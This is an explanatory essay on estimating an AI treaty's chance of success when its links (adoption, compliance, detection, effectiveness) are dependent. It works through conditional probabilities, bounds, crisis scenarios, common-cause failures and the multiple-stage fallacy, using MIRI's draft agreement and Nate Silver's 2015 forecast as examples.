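# Estimating whether an AI treaty will succeed when the steps are not independent

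## What a chained estimate of treaty success is

A chained estimate is a forecast made by splitting a large question into steps, assigning each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities. People use it to assess whether an international treaty could reduce the danger from advanced AI. In a typical version, with numbers invented for illustration, there is a 20% chance that the states that matter adopt the treaty, a 50% chance that they comply, a 50% chance that somebody detects a serious violation in time, and a 50% chance that the rules substantially reduce the danger.

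0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.025

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 2.5%. Although three of them are 50%, the product is low enough that many people who saw it would give up on the treaty. Whether they would be right depends on whether the steps influence one another, which the calculation leaves out.

The estimate matters because it usually informs a decision. A government has to judge whether years of negotiation are worth starting. A foundation has to judge whether to fund advocacy like Miotti's (2026) *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, which urges governments to act now and not wait for another warning shot. Both could spend the time and money on something else, such as national licensing of AI developers or better defences against AI-assisted attacks. Suppose one of those alternatives had a 10% chance of bringing the same benefit (another invented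 number). It would be a better choice than a treaty with a 2.5% chance of success but a worse one than a treaty with a 15% chance, so a mistake in the multiplication can reverse the decision.

### The four links

Each step in the chain is called a link. A hypothetical treaty can illustrate the links. In it, the United States and China cap the computation, or "compute", that anyone on their territory may use to train an AI model, and open their data centres to inspectors. Compute is counted in arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOP). More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, which is one reason why most of the proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) use a compute threshold to pick out the models that need oversight.

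Adoption means that the states that matter ratify the treaty and it enters into force. In the example, both the United States and China have to ratify. Fifty ratifications from countries without a large data centre would not count as adoption, even if the treaty were legally in force.

Compliance means that the parties keep the rules in all respects that matter to the danger. A secret training run at ten times the cap breaks this link, as does a government that deliberately ignores a company carrying one out, but minor breaches such as a late report or a mislabelled crate of chips do not.

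Detection means that somebody finds a serious violation in time to correct it. This looks feasible for large sites. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a possible treaty, pointed out that a single H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about as much power as an average home. A site with 50,000 of them needs as much electricity as a town, which is hard to hide. Scher was much less confident about small data centres, and worried that both countries might siphon off some chips before the inspectors came. If inspectors reach a hidden site a month after the forbidden model is finished and copied, they have found the violation too late to correct it, and the detection link has failed.

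Effectiveness means that the danger falls substantially if the parties keep the rules or correct their violations. A compute cap can be ineffective even if every party complies. Developers might find methods that reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute, or a country outside the treaty might build the dangerous system.

A speaker who says a treaty will work may have only some of these links in mind. When Scher argued that "the treaty works", he meant that it would stop the development of superintelligence if states implemented it. He then named political will as the most obvious missing piece. A listener who thought "works" included adoption would be far more optimistic than the talk justified.

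### When multiplying is valid

A probability can be read as a share of possible futures. If 1,000 futures look equally likely from today, a 20% chance of adoption means that the treaty enters into force, with the right states in it, in 200 of them.

The unconditional probability of compliance is an average over all 1,000 futures. Because 800 of them contain no treaty, compliance has to be read hypothetically, as whether these states would keep such rules if bound by them. If they would in 500 of the 1,000 futures, the probability is the 50% used in the calculation.

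The conditional probability of compliance, given adoption, is the share of the 200 treaty futures in which the parties comply. Nothing guarantees that this share is also one half. Perhaps governments ratify mainly when they have come to fear the technology themselves, and comply in 160 of the 200. The conditional probability is then 80%, and adoption and compliance hold together in 160 futures out of 1,000, or 16%. Multiplying the two averages, 20% and 50%, gives only 10%. Or perhaps governments ratify mostly for show and comply in 60 of the 200. Now the right answer is 6%, and the same 10% is too high. (All these counts are invented.)

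The general rule behind this is the chain rule of probability. With A for adoption, C for compliance, D for detection and E for effectiveness, it reads:

P(A and C and D and E) = P(A) × P(C given A) × P(D given A, C) × P(E given A, C, D)

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(C given A) is P(A and C) divided by P(A), just as 80% was 160 futures divided by 200. Multiplying it by P(A) cancels the division and leaves P(A and C). The third factor is P(A and C and D) divided by P(A and C), so multiplying by it leaves P(A and C and D). The fourth factor cancels in the same way, and the final product is the chance that all four links hold.

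Multiplying conditional probabilities is therefore always valid, however strongly the steps depend on each other, because each factor is conditioned on the earlier steps. The only technical requirement is that no condition has a probability of zero. The order doesn't affect the product, so a forecaster could begin with effectiveness and work backwards, using different factors. Adoption usually comes first because it is easier to judge how states would behave under a treaty after picturing which states have joined it and why.

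Multiplying unconditional probabilities is a shortcut that requires the links to be independent. Two links are independent when learning that one has held doesn't change the probability of the other, as with two tosses of a coin. For the whole chain, P(C given A) has to equal P(C), P(D given A, C) has to equal P(D), and P(E given A, C, D) has to equal P(E). If any of these equalities fails, the shortcut gives the right answer only if the errors happen to cancel.

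The calculation at the start does not show whether its probabilities are conditional, and a forecaster who has not decided whether they are does not yet have an estimate. If the 50% for compliance meant "in the futures where the treaty is in force", and the next two figures were conditional in the same way, then 2.5% is correct arithmetic and a critic can only dispute the inputs. If the 50% was a general impression of how often states keep their word, there is no justification for multiplying it by the other figures.

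### What an AI treaty would require

"An AI treaty" is also too vague to estimate a probability of success for. Two proposals from 2025 show how much the steps depend on the treaty's text.

The stricter one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a full draft with commentary. The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first two members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Some existing models already exceed that limit, including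 DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

The draft also restricts research into better AI algorithms, since these could increase capability even if compute were capped. Parties could request challenge inspections, which are visits to sites they find suspicious. They would also rely on their own intelligence services, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. States outside the agreement would face export controls on chips, then sanctions, and possibly stronger measures to disrupt their projects.

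Scher and colleagues believe that their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence if states implemented it at the time of writing, but they also say that the political will does not exist. In terms of the chain, they consider adoption unlikely but the later steps likely given adoption. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, developers would need only about fifteen months to bring a model like DeepSeek-R1 under the 10^24 ceiling. The chance that the agreement is effective, given adoption, therefore depends on when it is adopted, and a forecaster who applies the 2025 judgement to a treaty signed in 2030 is using the wrong conditional probability.

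The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, has no fixed ceiling of this kind. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold and revise it over time. Models above the threshold would undergo audits during development, and public bodies with access to the models' inner workings would carry out some of these audits. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk in a model, member states would have to ensure that its development paused. Developers would also face audits of their security and management, and cloud providers would report how much compute their customers used. Verification would combine tracking of chip sales, remote monitoring and on-site inspections. The United States and China would have to be parties to this treaty too.

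Under MIRI's draft, the effectiveness link depends on whether the ceiling is low enough and whether the research ban holds. Under the conditional treaty, it depends on whether the tests identify a dangerous model, and Scholefield and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to design evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. Compliance also differs, because MIRI's draft requires a government to enforce a standing ban, while the conditional treaty requires it to stop a particular company's project, perhaps a very valuable one, on the word of an auditor. A single 50% estimate for "an AI treaty" is an unstated average over the two.

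### Where things stand in December 2026

No binding treaty limits the development of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The closest thing to a precedent is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a binding treaty meant to keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The European Union had ratified it a month earlier, as the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows. The treaty enters into force after five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. None of the five has to come from the United States or China, so a training cap with the same entry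 rule could become law without being adopted in the sense used here.

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have held talks and reached one narrow understanding. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press, 2026). In November, after a further meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). That understanding concerns the use of weapons and does not limit what laboratories can train. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle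 AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, EconoTimes, 2026). The UN Secretary-General has since asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, but this request is still far short of a ratified cap (*Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, Xinhua, 2026).

Given this record, a high probability of adoption in the near future would be hard to defend. The 20% in the opening calculation is a placeholder, and a reader may well prefer a lower number. Changing it would not fix the problem with the other three factors, because each should be estimated on the assumption that the treaty has been adopted, however unlikely that is.

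Anyone who reads a figure like 2.5% therefore needs to know whether success at one link changes the odds at another, and in which direction. Multiplying unconditional probabilities tends to underestimate the treaty's chance of success when success at one link makes success at another more likely (positive dependence), and to overestimate it when success at one makes success at another less likely (negative dependence). Readers also need to know whether the dependence changes the treaty's value or only its chance of success. For example, if the United States and China ratified a cap that both already meant to stay under, the chances of adoption and compliance would rise together and the chained estimate would be much higher, but the treaty would not change how either country trains its models.

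## How to calculate with links that depend on one another

The 2.5% in the opening calculation would be flawed even if the links were independent, because it counts a future as a success only when all four links hold, and a treaty can work without all four. If the parties comply, it doesn't matter whether the inspectors would have found a serious violation.

### Required links and backup links

Adoption and effectiveness are required links, because the treaty cannot reduce the danger if either one fails. Detection is a backup link: the treaty needs it only if compliance fails. If the links are independent, and A, C, D and E now stand for their probabilities, the chance of success is:

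A × [C + (1 − C) × D] × E

The bracket covers the two ways in which a treaty in force can hold up. Either the parties comply, or they cheat and somebody finds out in time. These cannot both happen, so their probabilities add. With the same invented values as before:

0.20 × [0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50] × 0.50 = 0.075

Out of 1,000 futures, 200 contain the treaty. The parties comply in 100 of those and cheat in the other 100, and somebody catches the cheating in time in half of the cases where it occurs. That leaves 150 futures in which the rules hold up, and in 75 of them the rules substantially reduce the danger. The chance of success is therefore 7.5%, three times the original figure, even though the estimates for the individual links haven't changed.

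If the links are not independent, the same structure works with conditional probabilities:

P(A) × [P(C given A) × P(E given A, C) + P(not C given A) × P(D given A, not C) × P(E given A, not C, D)]

Detection is now the chance that inspectors catch a government that has decided to cheat and is presumably hiding it. In the all-four product, it was the chance that they would catch a hypothetical violation in a future where states comply. Effectiveness can also differ between the two branches, because a government that shuts down a secret training run under pressure still has the engineers who ran it and whatever they learned.

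The formula also assumes that somebody corrects the violation once it is known. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the Executive Council can respond to a confirmed violation by requiring extra monitoring, making the violator give up hardware or calling for sanctions (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). But the United States and China each hold a veto on the council, so either could presumably block a response to its own violation. The draft also authorises individual states to impose sanctions and, in extreme cases, to take targeted cyber or military action. A forecaster who doubts that anyone would use these powers can add correction as a separate link after detection. With an invented 80% chance that a detected violation is corrected, the estimate falls from 7.5% to 7.0%.

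### How many states have to join

A forecaster can make a similar mistake at the adoption link. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a treaty needs forty governments and each has a 90% chance of joining. Multiplying those chances gives about 1.5%, but if the treaty needs only five governments, it gives 59%. Both results are probably too low for the inputs, because governments watch each other and tend to join together. Even so, the estimate depends heavily on which governments' membership is essential.

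In *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?*, a post from November 2025, MIRI argues that the essential group is small, and that a halt to artificial superintelligence (ASI) can be effective without worldwide adoption if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them, and access to cloud computing. The argument depends on how few companies can make an AI chip. American firms, mostly NVIDIA, design the vast majority of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all of the processors in a couple of plants. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that etch the smallest transistors, and three Korean and American firms dominate production of the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need.

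A coalition with authority over these companies could refuse to sell chips to outsiders, whose existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. It would also monitor its own data centres to prevent outsiders from renting computing power there. A country without large numbers of advanced chips could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time. If a country tried anyway, the coalition could escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and finally to seizing or disabling the hardware.

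Under MIRI's proposal, a treaty can succeed without universal membership if the countries that stay outside are unable to build the dangerous system. If a country has a 60% chance of joining, and the coalition has a 70% chance of containing it if it doesn't, the chance that it poses no problem is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70, or 88% (again with invented inputs). In the four-link chain, containment is part of effectiveness. A forecaster who requires near-universal membership for adoption and then lowers the effectiveness estimate because of the holdouts has counted the same failure twice.

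The argument depends on several assumptions. The United States, China and their close allies all have to join the treaty, along with any other country that already owns very large numbers of advanced chips. China's membership also matters because the country is trying to replicate each step of the supply chain and could eventually supply countries that don't join. The supply chain has to stay narrow, and old chips have to wear out before their owners do something dangerous with them. Members have to be willing and able to disrupt a forbidden project, and the restrictions on research have to hold.

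In MIRI's full report, Scher and colleagues write that a halt must extend to all countries, and that a deal between the United States and China without global enforcement would probably fail within a couple of years, as the next closest developer caught up. This can be reconciled with the post if enforcement has to cover every country, including those that haven't joined. But Scher and colleagues expect that coverage from a coalition that is very worried about superintelligence, so their optimism about containment depends on why the members joined. If the same governments had signed mainly to protect their chip exports, a lower probability of containment would be appropriate.

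The research assumption looks like the weakest over a long period. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that algorithmic improvements will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, even if states accept the monitoring. If compute needs fall threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a thousandfold reduction takes a little over six years. However, in December 2025 MIRI published an analysis titled *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, and at that rate the same reduction takes about twenty months. The faster rate is for reproducing what somebody else has already achieved, so it may not apply to a capability that nobody has reached. It would still matter a great deal for a treaty signed shortly after a dangerous model had been trained.

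MIRI concedes that progress outside the coalition could in the extreme cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, though it expects that this would take a country with few chips many years. It also says that if members learn of an unsanctioned project and are not certain they can stop it, they may abandon the agreement and join the race. If they did, containment and compliance would fail together.

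Another proposal, by eva b on the forum LessWrong, starts with an agreement among middle powers. They would use export controls on AI hardware and software, and import restrictions on AI services, to press other countries to join, including superpowers. The forecaster would then have to estimate separately whether the middle powers form a coalition and whether that coalition then brings in the states with the chips. Both steps are required because the agreement is meant to complement a verification system like MIRI's, which prevents superintelligence only if it is widely adopted.

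### The range that the four averages allow

Once the structure is settled, it helps to know how far dependence between the links could move the answer. The Fréchet bounds give these limits without any assumption about how the links are related.

The probability that all four links hold cannot exceed the probability of the least likely link. That link is adoption, at 20%, so the probability that all four hold is at most 20%.

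For the lower limit, count failures. The chance that at least one link fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances of failure, because adding them up counts every failure at least once. If that sum is less than 100%, whatever remains must be futures in which nothing fails. For four links with probabilities p₁ to p₄, the sum of the failure chances is 4 − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄), which gives:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ − 3) ≤ P(all four hold) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄)

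The baseline unconditional probabilities of 20%, 50%, 50% and 50% add up to 1.7. Subtracting 3 gives a negative number, so the lower limit is zero. The chance of all four holding could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 20%, the smallest of the four probabilities.

Both extremes are possible with the same four averages. In the 1,000 futures described earlier, the treaty is in force in 200. If compliance, detection and effectiveness all hold in the same 500 futures, and those 500 include all 200 treaty futures, every adopted treaty succeeds and the probability of success is 20%. If the 200 treaty futures are all among the 500 in which states would break such rules, the probability is zero.

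The range is still zero to 20% if detection is treated as a backup. The upper limit stays at 20% because the treaty can't succeed without being adopted, and the lower limit stays at zero because the rules might not work in any future where it is adopted. The hypothetical alternative use of the money described earlier has a 10% chance of success, which is in the middle of this range. A foundation therefore can't decide from the four averages alone whether to fund the treaty or the alternative.

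The range of possible values is narrower when each link is very likely. If each of the four had a probability of 90%, the chance of all four holding would be between 60% and 90%, and multiplying them as if they were independent would give 66%, close to the bottom of that range. Partial knowledge also narrows the range. If a forecaster is confident that adoption and compliance hold together in only 16% of futures, the chance of all four can be no more than 16%. The bounds are most useful as a check on rhetoric, because whatever someone argues about a crisis or an arms race, the treaty cannot be more likely to succeed than to be adopted.

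### A crisis as a common cause

To choose a single number from that range, a forecaster has to explain why the links might succeed or fail together. One possible reason is a crisis. MIRI lists an alarming crisis or near miss among the developments that might prompt governments to act quickly, along with popular support for regulation and a better understanding of the danger among policymakers. A crisis might also make governments more willing to keep the rules, pay for inspections and close loopholes. It would take historical evidence to know whether real crises do this, and the numbers here only illustrate the arithmetic.

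Suppose there is a 25% chance of a serious AI crisis. If it happens, adoption has a 50% chance and each of the other links has an 80% chance. If it doesn't, adoption has a 10% chance and each of the others 40%. Within each scenario the links are independent, so the crisis is the only thing connecting them. (All of these values are invented.)

The unconditional probability of adoption is still 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 20%, and that of each of the other three links is still 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 50%. Anyone who asked only for these four probabilities would therefore still calculate 2.5%.

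Following 10,000 futures through the chain gives a different result:

| Futures in which... | Crisis | No crisis | Total | Share of the line above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anything happens | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 | – |
| the treaty is adopted | 1,250 | 750 | 2,000 | 20% |
| and the parties comply | 1,000 | 300 | 1,300 | 65% |
| and detection would work | 800 | 120 | 920 | 71% |
| and the rules are effective | 640 | 48 | 688 | 75% |

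All four links hold in 688 futures out of 10,000, or 6.9%. The last column contains the conditional probabilities that the chain rule requires, and multiplying them gives the same answer: 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.71 × 0.75 is about 0.069.

The conditional probabilities rise along the chain because each success is evidence that a crisis has occurred. Crises occur in 25% of all futures, but in 62.5% of those with a treaty (1,250 of 2,000). The share rises to 77% among treaty futures in which the parties also comply, and to 87% among those in which detection would work too. Adoption and compliance are correlated because a crisis makes both more likely. The example does not assume that a treaty causes compliance.

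The increase is smaller when detection serves as a backup. In the crisis futures, the parties comply in 1,000 of 1,250 and cheat in 250, but get caught in 200 of those. The rules therefore hold in 1,200 futures and are effective in 960 of them. Without a crisis, the parties comply in 300 of 750 futures and cheat in 450, but get caught in 180 of those. The rules hold in 480 futures and are effective in 192. The total is 1,152 out of 10,000, or 11.5%, compared with 7.5% under independence. Including the crisis multiplies this more realistic estimate by only about 1.5, compared with 2.75 for the estimate that requires all four links to hold.

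The reason is that positive dependence between compliance and detection raises the chance that both hold and lowers the chance that at least one holds by the same amount. Across all 10,000 futures, regardless of adoption, both would hold in 25% and at least one in 75% if the two links were independent. With the crisis, both hold in 28% and at least one in 72%. The two figures add up to 100% in both cases because their sum must equal the sum of the links' separate probabilities, 50% and 50%.

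When two links tend to fail together, a treaty that needs both is more likely to succeed than if they were independent, while a treaty that needs only one is less likely to. Cheating is most common when there has been no crisis, which is also when the inspectors are weakest. In the example, detection would work in 65% of treaty futures overall but in only 54% of those where somebody cheats. If detection failed in exactly the futures where compliance fails, having inspectors would not improve the treaty's chances at all.

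The overall estimate still rises, from 7.5% to 11.5%, because adoption and effectiveness are required links. Their correlation with the other links raises the estimate more than the weakened backup lowers it. The increase changes the hypothetical funding decision because it moves the estimate above the alternative's 10%.

The estimate also becomes very sensitive to the chance of a crisis. If everything within the two scenarios stayed the same, the treaty's chance of success would be 6.1% with a 10% chance of a crisis and 20.5% with a 50% chance. Of the 1,152 successes in the example, 960 follow a crisis, so anyone who accepts this model should spend more effort on the crisis column than on refining the averages.

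### Covariance

Covariance puts a number on how much two quantities move together. For two quantities X and Y, it is the average of the product of their deviations from their own averages. Multiplying this out gives an identity, in which E[ ] means an average over all futures and has nothing to do with the effectiveness link:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X,Y)

Let X be 1 in futures where compliance holds and 0 where it fails, and define Y the same way for detection. Then E[X] and E[Y] are the two unconditional probabilities, and E[XY] is the chance that both hold. In the crisis example, that chance is 28% and the product of the unconditional probabilities is 25%. The covariance is the difference, 0.03, which is the error a forecaster makes by multiplying the two probabilities.

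Engineers usually define positive and negative dependence in terms of failures, as Rausand does in *Risk Assessment*, and Rausand considers positive dependence more relevant in most risk analyses. Counting successes instead makes no difference, because two links that tend to fail together also tend to succeed together. If X and Y are 1 when their links succeed and 0 when they fail, the covariance of 1 − X and 1 − Y equals the covariance of X and Y.

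The identity also applies to a separate problem, in which the forecaster is unsure of the links' true probabilities. X and Y then stand for those probabilities. Suppose a treaty needs two links, and the forecaster thinks each has a true probability of either 80% or 20%, with even odds. The average is 50% for each. If the two doubts are unrelated, the four possible combinations are equally likely, and their products are 64%, 16%, 16% and 4%. These average 25%, the same as 50% times 50%, so being unsure about each link separately does not bias the product.

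The result changes if the forecaster doubts both links for the same reason. For example, the forecaster might not know whether governments take promises about AI seriously, and each link might have an 80% chance of holding if they do and a 20% chance if they don't. If the two cases are equally likely, the chance that both links hold is the average of 64% and 4%, which is 34%. Treating the links as independent would give 25%, and the difference, 0.09, is their covariance. The links can be correlated in this way without a crisis, and they might be entirely independent once the forecaster knew how governments behave.

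*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a forecasting contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, shows how uncertainty about each link affects a longer chain. It models AI catastrophe rather than a treaty, but the mathematics is the same. The essay used a six-step model and collected estimates for each step from 42 respondents. When every step is seriously uncertain, most combinations of estimates contain at least one low value, which is enough to make the whole product low. The essay concludes that the world is more likely than not to be one in which the risk is below 3%. The results of the two-link example are skewed in the same way, since three of its four combinations give 16% or less while the average is 25%.

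The average is normally the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to fund a treaty, because it is the chance of success given what they know. The skew matters if more research could reveal which combination is correct before they spend the money.

The survey also offers weak evidence that respondents' answers covary, meaning that people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gives 18.7%, while respondents' direct estimates of the whole risk average 23.2%. Among self-described experts, the figures are 29.6% and 39.1%. The essay reasonably treats the two methods as roughly consistent, but positive covariance would produce a gap in this direction. The evidence is weak because a person's direct estimate need not equal the product of their own answers for the steps.

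When a treaty forecast contains both kinds of covariance, the total is their sum. The first is the covariance of the events under each hypothesis about how the world works, averaged across the hypotheses. The second is the covariance of the links' probabilities across those hypotheses. In the compliance and detection example, crises produce a covariance of 0.03. If the forecaster is also unsure whether governments are serious, and puts both links at 60% if they are and 40% if they are not, with even odds, this adds 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.01, for a total of 0.04. There is then a 29% chance that both links hold and a 71% chance that at least one does.

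The distinction matters because evidence can remove only one of the two parts. A trial inspection programme might show whether governments are serious, and the 0.01 would disappear as the forecaster settled on one hypothesis. The 0.03 would remain, because a trial cannot show whether there will be a crisis in five years. Keeping the two parts separate also prevents double counting. Otherwise, a forecaster who has already built a crisis into the scenarios might add a general allowance for "correlated uncertainty" to cover the same thing.

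### What reliability engineering can lend

Engineers have dealt for decades with backups that fail together, especially in nuclear power. A reactor may have two emergency pumps in case one fails, but a single design fault or maintenance error can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

The simplest way to estimate its effect is the beta-factor model. It divides a component's total probability of failure, Q, into a part that affects the component alone and a part that takes out the whole group:

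Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Here β is the share of failures that have a common cause. Suppose each of two pumps has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail in 1 case out of 10,000. If β is 10%, the chance of a common-cause failure is already 10 in 10,000, and coincidental separate failures add a little under 1 more. The pair is almost eleven times as likely to fail as the independent calculation suggests. A third identical pump would barely help, because the common cause would take it out as well. (These inputs are also invented.)

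Compliance and detection resemble the two pumps in that the rules break down only if both fail, and a shared cause can make both fail. A new government that has lost interest in the treaty may start a secret project and obstruct inspectors at the same time. Adding a third or fourth verification method helps little if all of them depend on the same government's cooperation.

Methods that look different can still share a weak point. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handbook, describes a case at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998. Some of the plant's auxiliary feedwater pumps had electric motors and others had steam turbines, which should have protected them from failing for the same reason. But failures of the pump packing affected both types. Similarly, an AI treaty's chip register and site visits could both miss chips that a government hid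 before the register began.

The analogy is less helpful for calculating the numbers. In the beta-factor model, a common cause disables every component in the group, whereas a political crisis, or the absence of one, only shifts the odds. The model also adds the two parts of Q as though they never overlapped, which is accurate enough when failures are rare but not when each link fails half the time. The NRC also notes that current methods assume equally reliable components within a group, but in the baseline, adoption has a 20% chance of success and the other links have 50% each.

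Even for pumps and generators, analysts have largely replaced the beta-factor model with more detailed ones. The NRC's models use "alpha factors", which are estimates, based on past events, of how often one, two, three or more components fail together. The agency still considers the beta factor useful when information is scarce or a simple approach is appropriate, which is certainly the case for AI treaties. But nuclear analysts can check their assumptions against records, and a review of one database found 341 common-cause events between 1989 and 2021. Nobody has a comparable record of AI treaties, so a β for compliance and detection would be a judgement.

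### Why one correlation coefficient is not enough

A single statement such as "the links have a correlation of 0.3" would summarize all of this but lose detail. The correlation coefficient is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. For a link with probability p, the standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p), so it is 0.4 for adoption and 0.5 for each of the other links.

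Many of the correlations on that scale are impossible for events with different probabilities. Adoption and compliance can both happen in at most 20% of futures, which limits their covariance to 0.10. Their correlation can therefore be at most 0.10 ÷ (0.4 × 0.5), or 0.5, so a forecaster cannot coherently assign them a correlation of 0.8.

Small coefficients can also have large effects on a chain. In the crisis example, the correlation is 0.15 between adoption and each of the other links, and 0.12 between any two of the others. Many people would call these correlations weak, but they nearly triple the chance that all four links hold. The 0.12 correlation between compliance and detection raises the chance of success if a treaty needs both, but lowers it if either one is enough, so a forecaster can't interpret the coefficient without first deciding which links are required.

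Knowing the correlation between every pair of links may not be enough to calculate the chance that all of them hold. Suppose compliance and detection are independent, each with a 50% probability, and effectiveness holds exactly when both hold or both fail. Effectiveness then also has a 50% probability, and every pair has a correlation of zero. All three hold together 25% of the time, whenever compliance and detection both hold. If effectiveness instead holds exactly when only one of the other two does, all three never hold together. If all three links were independent, they would hold together 12.5% of the time. With an independent 20% chance of adoption, the chance that all four hold is 5%, 0% or 2.5% in these three cases, even though every correlation is zero in each.

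Fully describing four yes-or-no links takes fifteen numbers, because there are sixteen combinations of successes and failures and their probabilities must add up to 1. Four averages and six pairwise correlations are only ten numbers, so they leave the description incomplete. The crisis model needs only nine: the chance of a crisis, and the probability of each link with and without one. It assumes that only the crisis connects the links, which may be wrong. But a diplomat or an inspector can dispute a claim like "without a crisis, states would comply 40% of the time" and suggest another figure, whereas few people have any basis for choosing between a correlation of 0.12 and one of 0.2.

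## The multiple-stage fallacy and how to avoid it in treaty forecasts

The calculations so far take the conditional probabilities as given, but people find these hard to judge. Critics of chained estimates think that misjudging them usually makes the forecast far too low. Their standard example comes from American politics.

### Nate Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver divided the contest into six stages: an early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, a winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of surviving each one. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1/64, or about 1.6%. Morris (2016) recalled in Fortune that Silver's team had compared Trump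 with Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, whose campaigns had failed in the previous election cycle.

By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, pointed out the gap in a post that month and named the error the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone commits it by listing many stages and giving each too low a conditional probability, which produces a very low overall probability.

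The error in the last two stages explains only part of the miss. If Silver had kept 50% for each of the first four stages and used 74% for the last two together, his August forecast would have been 4.6%, about three times as high but still low. Even 74% is probably too high, because traders in March knew how comfortably Trump had got through the first four stages and which rivals were left. A conditional probability estimated in August would have to average over all the ways he might have got through those stages, including narrow escapes.

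Silver reviewed the forecast in May 2016. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he admitted to a big mistake and called the early forecasts overconfident, but he mainly blamed the fact that they were educated guesses without a statistical model behind them. He added that one event is weak evidence of whether a forecaster's probabilities are any good, and warned against overcorrecting for the next candidate of the same kind. Sam Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed about the missing model and discussed the suggestion that Silver should have started from 10–12%. To reach 11% with a 74% chance at the end, Trump would have needed about a 62% chance at each of the first four stages. An estimate of 50% instead of 62% would not have seemed foolish at any one stage, but four such differences, plus the larger one at the end, separate an 11% forecast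 from a 2% one.

### Yudkowsky's three complaints

Yudkowsky mainly objects that people multiply unconditional probabilities when they need conditional ones. When Silver estimated whether Trump could collect enough delegates, he was probably picturing Trump as he looked in August 2015. He should have pictured a candidate who had already won early states and outlasted most of the field. Yudkowsky adds that knowing the rule doesn't solve the problem, because people revise their beliefs less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one.

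Extending the earlier example of a forecaster who doubts two links for the same reason to six stages shows the size of the effect. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with an 80% chance at every stage, or a weak one, with a 20% chance. These numbers are invented, and the even split is generous to Trump. Each stage then has an unconditional probability of 50%, and multiplying six of them gives 1.6%. The correct answer is the average of 0.8⁶ and 0.2⁶, which is 13%. After four successes, the odds that he is a strong candidate are 256 to 1, and his chance of passing the last two stages is 64%. A forecaster who multiplied the correct unconditional probabilities would therefore underestimate his chance of winning the nomination by a factor of about eight.

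Yudkowsky also criticises people's reluctance to give any probability near 100%. If their estimates drift towards the middle of the scale, adding stages lowers the total whatever the subject. A treaty forecaster might split a 50% compliance link into four parts: the parties pass the necessary laws, fund an enforcement agency, control their companies and refrain from secret projects. The four conditional probabilities have to average about 84% to keep the total at 50%. A forecaster who gives each one 70% to be cautious gets 24%, although nothing about the treaty has changed. A forecaster who never goes above 80% for any link would give every ten-link treaty less than 11%.

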